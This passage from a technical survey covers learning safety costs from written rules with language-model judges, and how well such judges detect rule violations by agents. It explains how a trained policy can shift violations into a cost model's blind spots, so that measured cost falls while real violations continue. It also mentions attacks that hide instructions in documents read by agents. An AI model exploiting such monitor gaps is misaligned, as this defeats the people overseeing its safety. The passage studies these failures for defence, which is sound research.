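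Suppose an untrained agent commits 100 violations. In 98 of them it crosses open lava, which the model always flags. In the other two it walks on lava near a wall, which the text descriptor calls "glowing floor", a phrase the model never matches to the rule. Recall is therefore 98%. Training then penalizes crossing open lava, but the route along the wall still saves time at no inferred cost. If the agent moves all its shortcuts there, recall and inferred cost both drop to zero, the multiplier falls, and the training curves look like those of a perfectly safe agent. The agent doesn't have to detect the model's weakness for this to happen, because PPO makes any action more likely if it turns out better than average.

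A theorem by Shmueli and Shperberg makes the dependence on behaviour exact. Their agents learn inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts both the next state and the cost. The gap between real and predicted cost is the sum of two average errors at each step, one in the predicted cost and one in the predicted course of events. Both are averages over the states that the policy visits in the real system. PPO-CP uses trajectories from the environment itself, so only the error in the cost remains:

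$$J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_t-\hat c_t] .$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the expected total of the inferred costs $\hat c_t$. An error in an inferred cost affects this total only if the policy reaches the state where the error occurs, and it can dominate the total if the policy visits that state constantly. Policies visit states at different rates, so testing the inferred costs on an early policy's trajectories does not bound the error under a later policy.

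In their experiments, the world model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in two of the settings. This is weak evidence about misjudged violations, because in the StarCraft battle the cost predictor's own bias was less than 1% of the real cost. Most of the gap there must have come from wrong predictions of what would happen next.

### Over-optimising a learned model

The best measurements of this problem come from reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept improving.

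They measured how far training had moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) .$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes the damage from the proxy's flaws. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, after which further training makes the answers worse. More labels raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

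Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but the pattern has persisted since. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

More recent work relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of labelled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

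$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}} ,$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed. Their theory treats training as picking the best of many candidates whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of $n$ such candidates is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons can provide information on at most $2M$ candidates. The formula fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion very closely.

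The logarithm makes the problem hard to solve with labels alone. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. Optimising further than the labels support brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

These results apply to costs only by analogy. Training pushes a reward score up without limit, whereas PPO-Lagrangian stops pushing the inferred cost down once it is within the budget. The incentive to exploit errors comes instead from the task reward, which increases when the policy commits a useful violation that the model misses. If a cost were over-optimised, the inferred cost would therefore stay within the budget while the true cost exceeded it.

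*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that for PPO-BT, a baseline that learns its cost from preferences, the learned cost settled at the threshold but the true cost ended above the real limit. The same experiments also produced the opposite error, where the learned cost stayed high although the true cost was low, which made the policy overly cautious. Neither learned cost came from a language model reading a written rule, but the first result shows that a policy can break the real constraint even when its learned cost levels off at the threshold.

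### What theory can guarantee

The update of the multiplier provides a guarantee of its own. Each round raises the multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the excess of the measured cost $\hat C_k$ over the budget, because cutting it off at zero can only make it larger. Adding up $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\hat C_k-H\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K} .$$

If the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 4.5 over 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.02, the average cost over those rounds is at most 0.2 above the budget. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a result of this form for costs measured in the real system. The same algebra applies to inferred costs, but then it guarantees only that the inferred cost meets the budget.

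A policy can stay unsafe even when the multiplier is updated with the true cost. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which the cost predictor predicts the same cost for an unsafe action as for a safe one. The multiplier keeps growing because it depends on the true cost, but the policy stays unsafe. In the policy update, the multiplier scales a predicted cost difference of zero, so no value of the multiplier can change the update's direction.

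*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) studies agents that start without knowing the cost function. To have a high probability of avoiding violations during learning, the agent needs to know a strictly safe policy from the start. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost would be, the paper sets the weaker goal of keeping the total violation bounded.

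Corrupted feedback weakens such bounds further. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) gives a bound on total violation that includes terms proportional to total corruption. If each episode adds a fixed amount of corruption, these terms grow at least as fast as the number of episodes, and the bound no longer implies that the average violation goes to zero.

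The direction of the error can depend on how people give feedback. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers costs from labels on whole segments of a trajectory. A segment counts as unsafe if anything in it is unsafe, so the method can also assign a cost to harmless states that often occur near violations. With enough feedback, the inferred cost is on average at least as high as the true cost, which protects against violations but wastes budget. The error is guaranteed to disappear only if people label individual states.

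### Remedies and what they cost

Suppose a more conservative, lower similarity threshold raises recall from 90% to 98% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. In a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 25, the number of real violations allowed falls from about 22 to 5, because false positives use up more of the budget. If each violating step gains 0.6 reward, like the shortcut in the opening example, the agent loses about 10 reward per episode. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach. It accepts a generated cost function only if the function flags every known unsafe sample, and then measures how many safe samples the function flags.

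**Uncertainty estimates.** Several models can judge each step, and the step gets a cost of 1 if any of them flags it. If three models each miss a tenth of violations and their errors are independent, together they would miss only one in a thousand. But if each also has an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is almost 3%, or about 30 false alarms in 1,000 harmless steps, so no policy could meet a budget of 25 over those steps. If the models share a blind spot, which is likely when they learned from similar text, combining them adds false alarms without the expected gain in recall.

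Researchers can also add a margin to the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an intrinsic cost to the environment's cost, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) penalises both reward and cost according to the uncertainty of a learned model. The second method improved a policy on a real race car while satisfying the constraint during learning, so a policy can still improve under pessimistic estimates. However, the uncertainty it measures is about how the world behaves, and a language model can be confidently wrong about what a rule means.

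In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train language models against an upper estimate of the average cost, which adds a margin (a multiple of the standard deviation) to the mean. The trained model must then pass a statistical test on held-out prompts, or the algorithm returns no model. These precautions did not visibly reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 100 prompts with those from a method without the margin, and found them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. But the guarantee covers the learned cost model's scores, not actual harm, so the test would miss any kind of harm that the cost model misses. The guarantee also assumes that prompts after deployment resemble those in the test.

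To audit the inferred cost, people can label a random sample of steps from the current policy. The sample must include many unflagged steps, since only these reveal missed violations. If 300 unflagged steps contain no violations, an auditor can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 1% of all unflagged steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that could still mean almost ten missed violations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labeled unflagged steps with no violations.

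An audit can also recover lost reward. Once people have estimated $r$ and $f$, they can replace the budget with $rH+f(N-H)$, the inferred cost for $H$ real violations. For the model with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the corrected budget is 44 instead of 25. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it is about 54, which turns an impossible constraint into one the agent can meet. The correction is valid only while the error rates hold, so it needs new labels as the policy changes.

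Labels from whole episodes could be used directly to update the multiplier. In the StarCraft battle, Shmueli and Shperberg compared a multiplier based on predicted cost with one based on measured cost. Using measured cost reduced average losses from 2.49 to 2.05 with the same win rate of 95%, although the ranges overlap and each average comes from three runs. The simulator measured that cost without human labelling. With a written rule and no hand-written cost, people would have to judge the episodes, which is the work that inferred costs were supposed to save.

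Labelling the policy's own behaviour and retraining on those labels can also correct the model that produces the signal. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated a cycle of labelling the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. After one round, the true score became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at similar distances. Retraining on the labels from all rounds worked best, though the gains flattened after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four.

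The starting policy also mattered. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option, but it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far it can improve. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. If the same is true of costs, a developer who discovers that the cost model missed a type of violation may have to correct the model and also go back to a policy from before the agent learned to exploit the error.

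## How well can a model say outright whether a rule was broken?

A simple way to infer a cost is to give a language model the rule and a description of what the agent did, and ask whether the agent broke the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the resulting policies were worse than those trained with their similarity threshold. However, these were 2023 models, and they were only prompted. A later method combines the model's verdict with a similarity score. Researchers who study language-model agents have also measured how often such verdicts match people's.

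### A verdict multiplied by a similarity score

In SMALL, the method of Wang and colleagues for teams of agents, a generative model gives a verdict on every agent at every step. The prompt contains the written rule and a text about the agent's current surroundings, and asks for a plain "Yes" or "No". The version presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 names Qwen3-0.6B for this job, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. With $v^i_t$ equal to 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", the inferred cost of agent $i$ at step $t$ is

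$$\hat c^{\,i}_t = v^i_t\cdot\max\big(0,\;s(E_l,E^i_{o,t})\big).$$

$E_l$ is the embedding of the condensed rule, $E^i_{o,t}$ is the embedding of the agent's text, and $s$ is a score that rises with their cosine similarity. Suppose the rule allows grass but forbids water, and the agent is on grass. The similarity may be high because both texts mention grass, but the model's correct "No" sets the cost to zero. The verdict can only remove costs. If the model answers "No" to a real violation, the similarity score can't restore the cost.

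Multiplying also changes what one unit of cost means. If violations typically have a score of 0.6, each adds about 0.6 to the total, so a budget of 6 allows about ten violations instead of six.

Wang and colleagues tune the encoder with a triplet loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;\alpha+d(E^k_{1},E^k_{2})-d(E^k_{1},E^k_{3})\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity and $\alpha$ is the margin. In one of their triplets, the first rule tells robots to stay clear of blue circles, the second says the same in other words, and the third is about not hitting other robots. With a margin of 0.5 and distances of 0.3 and 0.6, the triplet adds 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2 to the sum. The loss for this triplet would reach zero if the third rule moved out to a distance of 0.8.

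### The LaMaSafe tasks

To test SMALL, Wang and colleagues built LaMaSafe, a benchmark with three simulated environments in which agents receive their rules and observations as text.

| Environment | Task | What adds to the hand-written cost | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two agents each look for their own ball | Entering forbidden terrain, collisions | Up to 300 |
| Goal | Point, car or ant-shaped robots move to targets | Touching hazards or vases, collisions | 1,000 |
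| Highway | Five learning cars drive among five other cars | 1 for breaking a rule, 5 for a crash | 50 |

The highway tasks use rules 264, 265, 267 and 268 of the UK Highway Code, which cover lanes and overtaking on motorways. Cars earn reward for avoiding crashes and for driving at 20 to 30 metres per second. SMALL reduced violations of all four rules, but in some cases it also reduced reward by 10 to 15%.

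The rules for the other environments vary less than "free-form language" suggests. Wang and colleagues list 83 rules for the grid in their 2024 preprint. Every rule allows lava and grass but forbids water and collisions, so one hand-written function would cover them all. The rules for the Goal tasks concern blue circles and collisions. Both sets of rules therefore test whether a model can understand many wordings of the same prohibition.

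The texts describing the agents' surroundings also create problems. In the grid, the descriptor has templates for a safe tile, a hazard tile, a neighbouring hazard and a neighbouring ball. None mentions another robot, so if the preprint's list is complete, no model could detect a collision from these texts. The template for a hazard tile also ends in "Hazard detected!", even for lava that the rule allows, so the model has to ignore those words to give the right verdict.

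In the Goal environment, the text gives distances to objects, such as a hazard three metres to the north. The hand-written cost counts a violation when the robot's edge comes within one metre of a hazard's centre. A rule to steer clear of blue circles doesn't include this limit, so the model has to guess it.

### Results for the ant robots

On the easy task with two ant robots, Wang and colleagues also tested SMALL without the verdict, again with three random seeds. Their baseline was HAPPO, a version of PPO for teams whose members have different policies. The table shows these results alongside two from the earlier comparison.

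| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO (baseline) | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| Without the verdict | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
| Without the language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |

SMALL had about three quarters fewer violations than HAPPO and earned 7% less reward, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. HAPPO received the rule only as an extra input and did not optimise any cost, so it had no reason to avoid hazards. The comparison therefore shows that SMALL's inferred cost has some effect, but not how it compares with a hand-written one.

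The 2024 preprint compared SMALL with agents trained on the hand-written cost, for four ants on the hard level, but showed the results only as learning curves. Most versions of SMALL did about as well as those agents or slightly worse. Where SMALL did better, Wang and colleagues suspect that it had accepted risky but rewarding moves close to hazards. Lou and colleagues instead attributed their own unusually good policies to false alarms that made the agents cautious. Neither group tested its explanation, and the 2026 version of the preprint leaves out the comparison.

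Removing the verdict hardly changed the cost but more than halved the reward, and here the ranges don't overlap. This is probably because many harmless texts have a similarity score above zero. If the score averaged 0.2 over 1,000 harmless steps, an agent that never broke the rule would still have an inferred cost of 200. The verdict sets most of these small costs to zero, so the agents can move about freely.

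The row without the language model is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say this version removes the model that gives the verdict. If so, its results should match the row without the verdict, but its reward and cost are both more than twice as high. Perhaps this version lacked the condensing step, as the earlier comparison with *longpath* assumed, but their description doesn't make this clear.

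It is also unclear which model gave the verdicts. After rounding, the figures for SMALL and its reduced versions match those in the May 2024 preprint, which predates Qwen3 and lists Llama3-8B as the model. The table therefore probably measures verdicts from a model 13 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, so it is poor evidence that such a small model is good enough.

Two other details make the results harder to use. The 2026 version defines the reward in the Goal tasks as minus the distance to the target, so no total could be above zero, yet all the rewards in the table are positive, so the experiments must have used a different reward. The preprint also lists a starting multiplier of 0.78 and a step size of 0.00001, which in practice is close to a fixed penalty. If the inferred cost exceeded the budget by 20, each update would raise the multiplier by only 0.0002, and a thousand updates would take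 it to 0.98.

To test whether language matters, Wang and colleagues replaced the rule's embedding with a random vector. Reward rose to 13.9 ± 2.7 and cost to 34.5 ± 5.8, and they conclude that SMALL depends on understanding the rule. But a random vector with hundreds of entries has a cosine similarity near zero with almost any text. If the random vectors also went into the cost formula, it would have given the agents almost no cost, whatever the verdict was. The embedding of a different rule would have been a better control, because the agents would still have received a cost for the wrong behaviour.

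Wang and colleagues measured reward and violations but did not report how often the model's verdicts were correct, although they could have used their simulators to check. The best evidence on accuracy comes from tests without a training loop.

### Verdicts on web agents

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) has the test most similar to inferring a cost. A model reads a written rule and a record of actions (9.3 on average) by a web agent, a language model that operates websites by clicking and typing. The model then decides whether the agent broke the rule. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step first. The benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, combines 733 records with 2,195 rules to make 59,997 pairs, of which 42.4% are violations.

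GPT-4o drafted the rules, and people edited them. People also labelled a sample of the pairs. Then gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled the rest the same way and sent doubtful cases back to people. Other annotators labelled 287 pairs from scratch and agreed with the benchmark on 89.8% of them.

Wen and colleagues report accuracy and F1. Together with the share of violations, these determine recall and the false-positive rate. If a share $e$ of all verdicts is wrong, the correctly flagged violations make up

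$$\frac{F_1\,e}{2(1-F_1)}$$

of all pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4, with an F1 of 0.868 and an error share of 0.102, this is 33.4% of all pairs, or 79% of the violations. The recall and false-positive columns below come from this calculation.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.5% | 89% | 8% | 305 ms |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 82% | 4% | 22.5 ms |
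| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 79% | 2% | 1,238 ms |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 87% | 9% | 51 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 42% | 11% | 26 ms |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.7% | 18% | 8% | 44 ms |

A program that never flagged anything would be right 57.6% of the time, so the smallest model in the table is barely useful. This is a bad sign for verdicts from a model of 0.6 billion parameters, though the texts in LaMaSafe are much simpler than a record of web actions. Performance also depends on training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the benchmark's own training pairs to produce PolicyGuard-4B almost doubled recall and cut false alarms by about two thirds.

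The top four models have nearly the same accuracy but make different errors, which matters a lot when their verdicts are used as a cost. Suppose a model gives one verdict per episode, and the budget allows violations in 5% of episodes. Llama-3.3-70B would flag 8% of harmless episodes, so even an agent that never broke the rule would exceed the budget. Claude Sonnet 4 would flag 2% of harmless episodes and 79% of violations, so an agent could break the rule in (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.79 − 0.02), or about 4%, of episodes and stay within the budget. Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore be the better source of cost here, even though it misses almost twice as many violations as Llama-3.3-70B.

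The labels limit how precisely we can interpret these figures. If a model agrees with the benchmark on 90% of pairs, and the benchmark agrees with people on about 90%, the model could agree with people on anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. Annotators disagreed mainly because rules were ambiguous or records needed specialist knowledge, and a better model wouldn't remove those disagreements.

Models trained to detect harmful content did badly. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, was 42.5% accurate, about the same as flagging every pair. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing. A model that has learned a fixed idea of harm may not be able to apply an arbitrary written rule, such as a limit of one cake per order.

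PolicyGuard-4B kept most of its accuracy on new websites. When Wen and colleagues trained it on four of their five domains and tested it on the fifth, average accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.8%, but all five domains come from the same collection of simulated websites. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports that another fine-tuned detector, DynaGuard-8B, transferred poorly to records of agents that use software tools. GPT-4o-mini, with only a prompt, had the highest F1 on the 25 violating and 25 compliant records. With 50 records, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the result suggests a problem with transfer but doesn't measure it precisely.

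### Safe or unsafe, without a written rule

In other tests, the model is given no specific rule and has to judge only whether an agent behaved safely. *R-Judge* (2024) tested 11 models this way and found them far from perfect at recognizing risk. Fine-tuning helped, but simple changes to the prompt did not.

In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, ASSEBench, with 2,293 records that human experts labelled safe or unsafe. It separates safety cases, where an agent causes harm by its own mistake, from security cases, where someone attacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document. The table gives the accuracy of four of the ten models they tested with a plain prompt.

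| Model | Safety (1,476 records) | Security (817 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 49.7% |

A single human annotator matched the final labels on 94.3% of the security records, and all four models scored well below that. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

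Part of the disagreement is about how strictly to judge borderline cases. Luo and colleagues relabelled the borderline safety records twice, once strictly and once leniently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 83.5% of records under the strict labels and 74.1% under the lenient ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 78.2% under the strict labels and 90.0% under the lenient ones. Which model is the better judge therefore depends on how borderline cases should be decided. That decision belongs to whoever writes the rule, but a constraint such as "be careful with private data" leaves it to the model.

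AgentAuditor conveys the standard through examples. It groups similar records and selects one from each group, which together make up about a tenth of the dataset. The model then explains why people labelled each selected record safe or unsafe. For each new record, the prompt includes the three most similar examples and their explanations. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score rose from 67.8% to 90.9% on the safety records. On R-Judge it reached 96.1%, compared with 95.7% for a single annotator.

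A tenth of 1,476 records is only about 150 human labels, which many developers could collect. Keeping the examples similar to the new cases is harder. A policy in training keeps producing new behaviour, so developers would need to update the examples as it trains.

### Verdicts on physical risk

Robots need a judge that understands physical harm, and Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test models for this understanding. The first, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), compares a model's judgments with people's on whether an instruction to a robot is desirable in its context. The model makes these judgments with or without a written constitution.

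For the second version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) used a generative model to turn hospital reports of real injuries into 319 short scenarios, each with an action that someone might take. Five people answered multiple-choice questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped cases on which the five disagreed too much.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy when picking the right type of injury from four options. Scores were lower for judging an action: the best models reached 74% on whether it would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk, and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. These two questions are more relevant to a constraint cost, which depends on an action's effect. A model may correctly identify a pill as dangerous to a child but misjudge whether a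 particular response reduces the danger.

These figures don't give a false-positive rate for rule violations. An answer of "reduces risk" where people chose "eliminates risk" counts as an error, but both answers would probably lead to a cost of zero. On the other hand, the filtering removed ambiguous scenarios, and a robot in training would encounter many of them.

Smaller models again did worse. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 on the type of injury and 19% less accurate on whether the risk was severe. Jindal and colleagues worry about this gap because robots often need fast models that run on board. The gap also matters in training, because every step needs a verdict and each verdict costs money.

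Another part of the benchmark contains 164 images with constraints such as a maximum weight the robot can lift. When asked to point to objects the robot could handle, models pointed to a forbidden one in 38.6 to 75% of cases. This measures whether a model can obey a rule itself, and the same model may or may not be better at judging another agent's choice. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) criticises an earlier interactive benchmark for a similar mixture of perception and planning, and tests only whether models can detect unsafe actions by household robots.

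Jindal and colleagues' results date from September 2025. According to *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

### From one record to every step

A judge in a training loop like SMALL's gives a verdict on a single step. Most of the tests above score one verdict on a whole record, so their error rates don't apply to single steps. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows the difficulty on 114 records of several agents working together, with 1,709 calls to software tools. The guard checks every call, but the human labels apply to whole records. With 15 calls per record, a false-positive rate of 1% per call would put at least one false flag in 14% of harmless records.

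AgentPolicyForge uses a second pass to filter out false flags. For each suspected violation, the model has to quote the policy clause that the agent broke, and an ordinary program checks that the quotation appears in the input. The same model then reviews the finding and rejects it if, for example, the rule was optional or did not apply to that agent. Such a pass takes little compute when flags are rare, but it can't recover a violation that the first pass missed.

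TS-Bench, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses for evaluation, is closer to the situation in training. The model is given the history so far and one proposed tool call, and must judge whether carrying out the call would be unsafe.

Wen and colleagues also tested how well models judge partial records. They cut violating records off after one to five actions and labelled them again. Most models were more accurate after one action than after five, which Wen and colleagues suggest is because the first action often reveals where the agent is heading. The high accuracy may also reflect a lack of violations in the shortest records. Llama-3.2-3B caught only 18% of violations in complete records but was 90.9% accurate after one action. A model that flags so few violations can be that accurate only if few of the one-action records were violations. Accuracy on short records would then be a poor guide to recall,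 which is what a step-by-step cost needs.

### Wording and repeated queries

Changing the prompt can affect the error rates more than changing the model does. Luo and colleagues tested parts of AgentAuditor on R-Judge, using Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking throughout. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1 they report.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
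| Plain question | 81.2% | 82.6% | 20% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 89.6% | 35% |
| Three random examples with reasoning | 82.8% | 92.7% | 28% |
| Three similar examples without reasoning | 83.3% | 81.2% | 14% |
| Three similar examples with reasoning | 96.1% | 96.3% | 4% |

Asking the model to reason without giving it examples caught more unsafe records but raised many more false alarms, because the model focused on unlikely risks. In a training loop, adding this instruction could make a cost budget impossible to meet. Even a 4% false alarm rate would be too high if the model judged every step.

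The wording of the request may matter less. *AgentVidBench* (2026) scores agents that answer questions about videos, and its scores stayed stable across three judge models and several phrasings of the scoring instructions. But the judge looks for specific evidence listed in advance, and its scores track whether the agent found the right answer. This suggests that a detailed list of what counts as a violation would also make verdicts on rules more stable, though someone would have to write that list.

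There is less evidence on whether a model gives the same verdict twice. Luo and colleagues name inconsistency as a common weakness of language models used as judges. Wen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0. The model therefore always chose its most probable answer, so their results can't show how often a verdict would change at a higher temperature.

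An inconsistent judge can be better for training than a consistent one. If a model flags a certain kind of violation half of the time, the violation's average cost is 0.5, so the policy still has a reason to avoid it. If the model always misses the violation, the cost is zero and the policy has no such reason. Random errors make the cost noisier, but a majority vote can reduce them. With three independent verdicts that are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, though this takes three times as much computation.

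### The price of millions of verdicts

PPO-CP needs its large model at most once per episode, whereas SMALL needs a verdict for each agent at every step. For two ants, 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would require 20 million verdicts. At the speeds Wen and colleagues measured, running the queries one at a time would take about 5 days with PolicyGuard-4B, 71 days with Llama-3.3-70B and 287 days with Claude Sonnet 4. Running many queries at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation, and Llama-3.3-70B needs about 18 times as much computation per verdict as PolicyGuard-4B. The real figures could be lower, because a description of one step would usually be shorter than the records Wen and colleagues used.

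The queries would also be expensive. If each one contained 300 tokens (word fragments, which providers charge by) and a million tokens cost $1, the 20 million verdicts would cost $6,000 for one training run. Testing five versions of a method with three seeds each, as in the ant experiments, would cost $90,000.

In SMALL, a program could skip the query whenever the similarity score is zero or less, because the cost is then zero anyway. It could also store verdicts and reuse them. The four grid templates produce only eight different sentences, so with 83 rules there are 664 combinations, which a large model could judge in a few minutes. People could also check them by hand, but they would then have a complete table of costs and no longer need the model. Storing verdicts saves far fewer queries in the Goal tasks, where distances keep changing and few texts repeat exactly.

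Another option is to judge a random tenth of the steps and multiply each resulting cost by ten. The average stays correct, but the estimate for an episode with five violations would have a standard deviation of 6.7. Averaging over 100 such episodes reduces this to 0.67, which is accurate enough for updating the multiplier. Sampling would harm the policy update more, because PPO depends on linking violations to the actions that led to them, and nine out of ten violations would carry no cost.

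## Can a model judge rules about a whole sequence of actions?

A single step isn't enough to tell whether an agent has broken a rule about the order of events, such as "After you touch lava, don't step on grass." The same is true of rules about running totals. Suppose an agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 on each lava tile and 2 on each grass tile, and must not run out. The same step onto grass is allowed with 12 points left but breaks the rule with 2.

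Dong and colleagues built the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) for rules about a whole sequence of actions and presented it at NeurIPS 2024. TTCT compares the rule with the whole trajectory so far and also assigns some cost to the steps that lead up to a violation.

### Why a late cost teaches slowly

A hand-written cost for the lava-then-grass rule stays at 0 until the agent breaks the rule. If the agent touches lava at step 4 and reaches grass at step 60, the cost comes 56 steps after the action that made grass dangerous. PPO-Lagrangian then needs many episodes to learn that touching lava raises future cost.

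Suppose that an early touch of lava raises the chance of a violation from 40% to 60%. Each episode ends with a total cost of either 0 or 1, so the difference in average cost reaches two standard errors only after about 50 episodes with an early touch and 50 without. A cost of 0.2 at the lava step would give the agent the same information in every episode.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, an episode ends at the first violation, so the average cost is the share of episodes with a violation. Plain PPO, which ignores the rules, broke them in 88% of grid-world episodes. PPO-Lagrangian with a hand-written cost still broke them in 61%.

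### Comparing a trajectory with a rule

Yang and colleagues needed an extra network for rules about the order of events. TTCT uses the same two encoders for every kind of rule. BERT turns the rule $y$ into an embedding $L$. Small networks turn each state and action into a vector, and a causal transformer turns the sequence of vectors into embeddings $H_1,\dots,H_T$. "Causal" means that each output depends only on the current and earlier steps, so $H_t$ represents the first $t$ steps. Only the text encoder benefits from pre-training on ordinary language, while the trajectory encoder has to learn from behaviour in the environment.

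The similarity of trajectory $\tau$ to the rule at step $t$ is

$$\text{sim}_t(\tau,y)=e^{\alpha}\cos(H_t,L),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned scale. As in PPO-CP, a high similarity means that the agent has broken the rule.

The training data consist of pairs, each with a trajectory and a rule that the trajectory breaks at its last step. For every trajectory in a batch of $N$ pairs, TTCT converts the similarities to all the rules in the batch into shares:

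$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\text{sim}_T(\tau,y_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}_T(\tau,y_j))}.$$

If a trajectory's similarities to three rules are 2, 1 and 0, the rules get shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The contrastive loss is the KL divergence between these shares and target shares, which are higher for the rules that the trajectory breaks. Several rules can have high targets at once. For example, an agent that crosses water and then touches lava breaks both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". TTCT also applies the loss in the other direction, from each rule to all the trajectories.

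This loss uses only the final embedding, so it doesn't teach the encoder when the violation happens. A second loss therefore compares the steps within one trajectory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WT}}=-\frac1T\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t)+\log p_T\Big),\qquad p_t=\frac{\exp(\text{sim}_t(\tau,y))}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(\text{sim}_k(\tau,y))}.$$

The loss is small if the last step, where the agent breaks the rule, has nearly all of the share.

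### One rule over six steps

The next table applies the lava-then-grass rule to a short trajectory. The similarities and inferred costs are invented, and the threshold for a violation is a similarity of 3.

| Step | Tile | Hand-written cost | Similarity | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor | 0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Grass | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Floor | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Lava | 0 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
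| 5 | Floor | 0 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Grass | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |

Step 6 has 80% of the share, and the within-trajectory loss is 0.07. If the encoder got the order of events wrong, so that the two grass steps swapped similarities, the loss would be 0.92. Training therefore pushes the encoder to distinguish grass before lava from grass after it.

At steps below the threshold, the cost comes from what Dong and colleagues call the cost assignment component:

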